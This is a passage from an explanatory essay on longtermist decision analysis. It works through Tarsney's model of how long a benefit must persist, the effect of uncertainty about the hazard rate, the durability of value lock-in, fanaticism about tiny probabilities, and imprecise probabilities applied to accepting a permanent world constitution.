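Since p × v is 0.00012 healthy years per calendar year, the benefit must last about 83 million years on average to match the health programmes. In the other model, humanity spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. Because ∫ t³e^(−rt) dt equals 6/r⁴, cutting r by a factor of ten can multiply the benefit by 10,000.

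| Assumptions | How long the benefit must persist on average |
|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | 83 million years |
| Humanity settles other stars | 7,400 years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, but p is 5,000 times higher and each year is 100 times as valuable | 170 years |

The required persistence therefore depends heavily on space settlement and on how much one donor can achieve. Tarsney also assumes that r stays constant, partly for simplicity and partly to make the case for long-term work harder to prove. A successful lock-in would break this assumption if it made later upheavals less likely.

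Uncertainty about r makes the case stronger. Suppose someone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to settling the stars and, if that happens, a 1 in 1,000 chance to r being as low as 1 in a million a year. The chance of both is one in a million. If both hold, the research is worth about 47 million times as much as the health programmes, so this possibility alone makes its expected value about 47 times theirs.

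Economists know a version of this effect. Ord notes that Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about a constant discount rate makes the effective rate fall over time. The mixture with a 20% weight starts with an average hazard of 0.4% a year. An analyst who discounted at that rate every year would count a harm in year 1,000 at less than 2% of its full value, although the regime has a 21% chance of lasting that long.

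In this model, how long a lock-in makes a difference depends on how long it would last and how long similar values would take to become established without it. Suppose a constitution would last a million years on average, but that without it, some other group would establish much the same values at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. The constitution's own rate of ending is one in a million a year, and the two rates add, so creating it now makes a difference for only about 999 years. Tarsney suspects that this problem affects reforms of values and institutions more than efforts to prevent extinction, because later generations can undo the reforms or achieve them anyway. MacAskill replies in the same Forethought essay that extinction has a similar problem. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals didn't, and he puts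 the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space at around 50%. Preventing extinction might then be worth 75% less than it seems. Both arguments are reasonable, but the comparison depends on rates that nobody has measured.

### When the answer rests on a tiny chance

Tarsney is uneasy about fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what to do. As a rough test, he suggests ignoring the best and worst outcomes up to some small probability, and finding how large that probability must be before the preferred option changes. For the pandemic research, he thinks it could be as small as 10^−18 on pessimistic assumptions, or 10^−8 or more on optimistic ones. A reviewer wanted to give some of the most optimistic assumptions about space a probability of perhaps 10^−1000, which is too low for them to affect the result. Tarsney called this overconfident,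 and Ord and colleagues' formula supports him, since no argument against space settlement is reliable enough to justify a probability that low.

The worry about tiny probabilities applies more to some people than to others. A donor with $1 million has a tiny chance of affecting whether a lock-in happens, but a government that can veto a world constitution has a large one. If that government gives the constitution a 20% chance of lasting a million years, none of the probabilities in its calculation are tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes a similar reply about AI catastrophe, where the probabilities people propose are far from tiny.

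Other decisions don't require estimating the tail. A dissident who hopes to see the regime fall within 40 years has a 15% chance if the weight on the mechanism is 20%, and an 18% chance if it is 1%. For horizons this short, ordinary historical hazard rates are good enough, and the regime's chance of surviving to a given date is more useful than its mean or median lifespan.

Tarsney assumes precise probabilities throughout but mentions imprecise probabilities as an alternative that deserves study. A forecaster who uses these replaces the single weight of 20% with a range, such as 1% to 50%, and treats every value in it as acceptable. On a cautious version of this approach, one option is clearly better than another only if it is better for every weight in the range.

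Suppose a government could end a war by accepting a permanent world constitution. Peace would add 1,000 units of welfare, and the constitution would subtract 0.01 units for each year it lasted. If the mechanism would make it last a million years, the expected loss is about 100 units at a weight of 1% and 2,000 at 20%. The government should accept at weights below about 10% and refuse above that, so the decision depends on which weight in the range is right. If the mechanism would make the constitution last a billion years, the expected loss is at least 100,000 units for every weight in the range, and the government should refuse. Using the median lifespan at a weight of 20%, 196 years, would give a loss of about 2 units in both cases.

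In the million-year case, the government could try to narrow the range by testing the AI systems that would enforce the constitution. It could also negotiate an expiry date. A constitution certain to end after 50,000 years would cause a loss of at most 500 units, so accepting it would be better at every weight.
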